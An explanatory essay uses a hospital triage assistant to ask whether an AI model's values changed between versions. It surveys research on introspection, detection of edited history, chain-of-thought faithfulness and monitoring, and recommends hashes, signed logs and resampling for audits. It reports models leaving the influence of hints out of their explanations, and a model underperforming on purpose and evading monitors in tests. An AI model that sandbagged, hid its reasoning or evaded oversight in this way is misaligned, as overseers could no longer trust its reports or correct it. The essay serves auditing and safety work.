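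More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditing model continues an existing session as the same user. Its instructions are to write informally, with typing errors, and to share only what that user would have reason to share.

The hospital already has real cases to use, because its records include the notes and rating for every patient the assistant rated in March. In June, it can send a sample of those notes again with new dates and compare the ratings, though the provider may have stored the original notes. To know how much the ratings vary by chance, the hospital would also need to have sent some of the notes twice in March.

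## The model's own account and its written reasoning

The nurse could also ask the assistant whether its values have changed since March. If it replies that they have not and that it still puts patients' safety first, the reply is almost worthless as evidence of continuity, because the model has nothing to compare itself with. Its weights contain no copy of the earlier ones, and it has only what the software saved from earlier sessions. A note saved in March might list the assistant's priorities, but a model with different priorities could read the same note and agree with it.

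An altered model would probably give the same reply. The developer may have trained it to describe itself as safe, and an update that lowers the urgency it assigns to chest pain need not affect that description. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of a change in values at 20 per cent. Suppose also that an unchanged assistant would deny any change 99 per cent of the time, and a changed one 97 per cent. A denial would then lower the chance only to 19.7 per cent. An admission would raise it to 43 per cent and would be a reason to investigate.

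A model with access to its own weight files could do better by hashing them and comparing the result with the March manifest. The evidence would then be the hash, which the hospital could check without asking the model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with such access, an open model with 27 billion parameters that diagnosed its own errors and edited its weights. The edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had never seen.

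### When someone tells the model it has changed

A user might write, "You were retrained last night and now treat chest pain as less urgent," or the same sentence might appear in a document the model is summarising. The claim may be true, since providers do update their models, but the model cannot confirm it from memory. If it simply acted on the claim, anyone could change its behaviour by telling it that it had been retrained.

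Without tools, the model cannot tell whether it was altered between sessions. With tools, it could look up the provider's release notes, verify the signature on the current manifest, or run stored test cases in a fresh session and compare the ratings with those from March. The results would reach the model as text, which a dishonest operator could forge, so the hospital should run these checks itself if the answer matters.

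Asking a model about its own state does not reliably show whether it has been altered. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights used. They used 240 variants of these questions. The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit versions reported quantization more often and others did not, which the researchers attribute to damaged performance. Showing the models their own earlier answers did not help.

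A simple classifier that read the models' activations immediately after the first quantized layer identified each model's precision with almost 100 per cent accuracy. A classifier that read the generated text scored just under 40 per cent, where guessing would score 33.

Izawa and colleagues then trained an adapter to report the precision. It was always right for the quantization method it was trained on, but 8-bit models quantized with other methods always answered "16-bit". An auditor who can measure the activations directly would therefore learn much more than one who asks the model.

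### Describing a trained disposition

Models can sometimes describe what training has made them do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. In one setting, they trained models to choose a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. These models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked afterwards about their attitude to risk. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

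Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models, using a very small adapter in a single layer. The models described their trained behaviour correctly in 100 per cent of answers about risk and 85 per cent of answers about insecure code. In a third setting, they trained the model to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word. The model described this goal correctly in 56 or 66 per cent of answers, depending on the word.

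These models reported their current disposition, not whether it had changed. The hospital would therefore do better to ask the assistant how urgent it considers chest pain, once in March and again in June, than to ask it in June whether it has changed.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether a model's description of itself changes when training alters its behavior, and again when further training reverses the alteration. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in general, and then on correct material from the same field. Across 15 model versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated with their measured harmfulness at 0.79.

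The self-ratings recovered faster than the behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, corrective training lowered the trivia models' average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness figures count the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a hospital that relied on self-ratings after a repair could conclude too early that the repair had worked.

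Some altered models describe themselves wrongly every time they are asked. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful material. They showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked it 150 times which one it resembled.

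| Training material | Chose the badly behaved system | Gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 96 to 100 per cent of trials | 87 to 93 per cent of questions |
| Insecure code | Never | 65 per cent of questions |
| Security advice | Never | 97 per cent of questions |
| Legal advice | Never | 92 per cent of questions |

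Betley's models reported writing insecure code, but this insecure-code model always chose the well-behaved description. These results are compatible because the first question was about a specific habit and the second was about the model's general character, so the hospital should ask about particular decisions.

Even the accurate answers in the first row may not come from self-examination. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that harmful training may lead a model to play a malicious character, which would describe itself as malicious whether or not the model had access to its internal state.

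An auditor with access to a model's weights may be able to tell when its self-description is reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions for fictional characters with hidden preferences. With enough training, some models could report those preferences accurately, although they had not been trained to report them. The internal components used for decisions and for reports were more alike in these models than in models that reported inaccurately. The experiment used artificial preferences, so it is unclear whether the method would work for medical priorities.

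### Noticing an injected concept

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models can notice direct interference with their internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained the activity pattern for a word by recording a model's activations when a user asked about that word and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

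At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

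The model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested it had recognised the concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection was possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Measurements inside the model showed clear signs of detection that weakened in its last layers. A model's denial may therefore reflect how it has learned to answer more than what it can detect.

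Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such reports show. Lindsey compared normal trials with injected ones, so a model could succeed by noticing something unusual, without recognising interference with its activations. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish between the two. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel could not run the test on Claude, but their result shows that a user's text alone can lead a model to report tampering.

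An injection also differs from an update because it disturbs a model during one answer, while new weights change what is normal for the model. The closest real case is the steering vector that Anthropic listed among the possible hidden safeguards for Claude Fable 5. If Lindsey's result carried over, a model asked directly might notice such a vector about one time in five. But Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best, and an operator would have no reason to do the same.

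### Detecting edited history

A model can read the earlier turns that software sends with each request, but someone may have edited them or inserted words under the model's name, a practice called prefilling. Lindsey prefilled "bread" as Opus 4.1's answer where the word made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the prefilled answer, it often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

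*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 1,527 harmless questions such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. Asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning. When the researchers asked models only to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration.

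The models often relied on superficial clues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models more likely to detect it. Opus 4.5 also mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. In transcripts of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing most of its own successful work.

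Models seem especially poor at detecting changes to their chain of thought, the text they write before answering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the texts they showed to four open models and warned the models about possible alterations. Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so when they did notice a change, they were probably responding to general oddness in the text.

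The hospital can check for edits without relying on this ability. If its own software stores the conversation and sends it with each request, the hospital can compare its copy with the provider's log. If the provider stores the conversation, a signed hash of every turn will reveal later edits that the model would probably miss.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

The assistant might write in its chain of thought that the man's pain followed exercise, that his pulse was normal and that he could therefore wait. This looks like a record of the reasoning behind the rating. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether such texts are complete by giving models questions with hints about the answer. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint influenced it, so a complete account should mention the hint.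 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on such systems, reports that models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

Later tests on other models found more acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint instead of giving the correct answer. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the chain of thought nor the answer acknowledged the hint. In more than half, someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its answers.

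These percentages depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method classified 69.7 per cent of the texts as faithful and another 82.6 per cent. Still, the gap between reasoning and answer is large enough to matter to the hospital. Many services withhold the full chain of thought, so the nurse may see only the explanation in the answer, which is much less likely to mention an improper influence.

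A hint may be missing for more than one reason. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may cause an obvious error in the reasoning, or may slightly bias many steps without any one sentence revealing it. In the second case, a doctor could read the assistant's chain of thought about the man, find every sentence reasonable and still not see why the assistant rated him as able to wait.

### Monitorability in 2026

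Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. It depends partly on whether the model can control what it writes there. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in March OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, giving them simple instructions for their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, which suggested that they would also have trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor.

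Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Forkast reports a controllability score of 60.9 per cent for Astra, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. It also reports that a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of the cases in which Astra tried to evade oversight.

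Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and says it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to a system card passage quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports.

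A hospital that switched from Sol to Astra between March and June could easily misread differences in the models' written reasoning. If the March reasoning sometimes mentioned crowded wards and the June reasoning never did, Astra might be ignoring the crowding, or it might be taking it into account without mentioning it. Small differences in wording are no better as evidence, because rounding alone can make the same model write different reasoning.

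The chain of thought is still worth keeping. On difficult problems, a model may need to write out intermediate steps, which gives a reader more to check. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A sentence that reveals one influence on a decision is also useful, even if the model leaves out others. If the model writes that the man can wait because beds are short, the hospital knows what to investigate.

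The absence of a mention is harder to interpret, because its significance depends on how often the assistant mentions real influences. Suppose there is an even chance that bed shortages influenced the rating, and the assistant never mentions them when they had no influence. If it mentions 88.2 per cent of real influences in at least one of the two texts, as Young's models did, then finding no mention in either text reduces the chance to about 11 per cent. If it mentions only 11 per cent of them, the chance falls only to 47 per cent.

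### Three claims about the text

Suppose the provider gives the hospital the chain of thought behind the disputed rating. It may be making three different claims about the text.

| Claim | Can it be proved? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The approved model produced this text | Yes | A cryptographic proof covering every token |
| Nobody has edited this text | Yes, from the moment of signing | A signature or a hash that the hospital received at the time |
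| This text describes the computation that decided the rating | No | Experiments that change the text or the input |

The approved model may have written a text that somebody later edited, and an unedited text may come from another model. Even an unedited text from the approved model may misrepresent the model's reasoning. A proof of inference would be equally valid if the model wrote a misleading explanation, because the proof does not depend on what the words mean.

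Asking the model to confirm its explanation adds little. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted into models' reasoning reasons for leaving out an expected item, such as Einstein's name. The insertions affected the answers, but the models did not report this influence.

An auditor who can run the model can test the third claim by experiment. *Thought Branches* recommends resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from chosen points in its reasoning to see how each sentence affects the answer. For example, the auditor could remove the sentence about exercise and generate 100 continuations, then another 100 with the sentence in place. If the man is rated as able to wait in 30 of the first set and 90 of the second, the sentence influenced the rating. If the numbers are about the same, the sentence probably had little effect, however convincing it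 sounds.

The auditor should also vary the input, as in the test of a saved note. If removing the ward's bed count raised the man's urgency rating, but the written reasoning never mentioned beds, then that reasoning left out a cause of the rating. Comparing activations can suggest other factors to vary, but no series of experiments can prove that the written reasoning is complete, because the auditor may overlook a factor that mattered.
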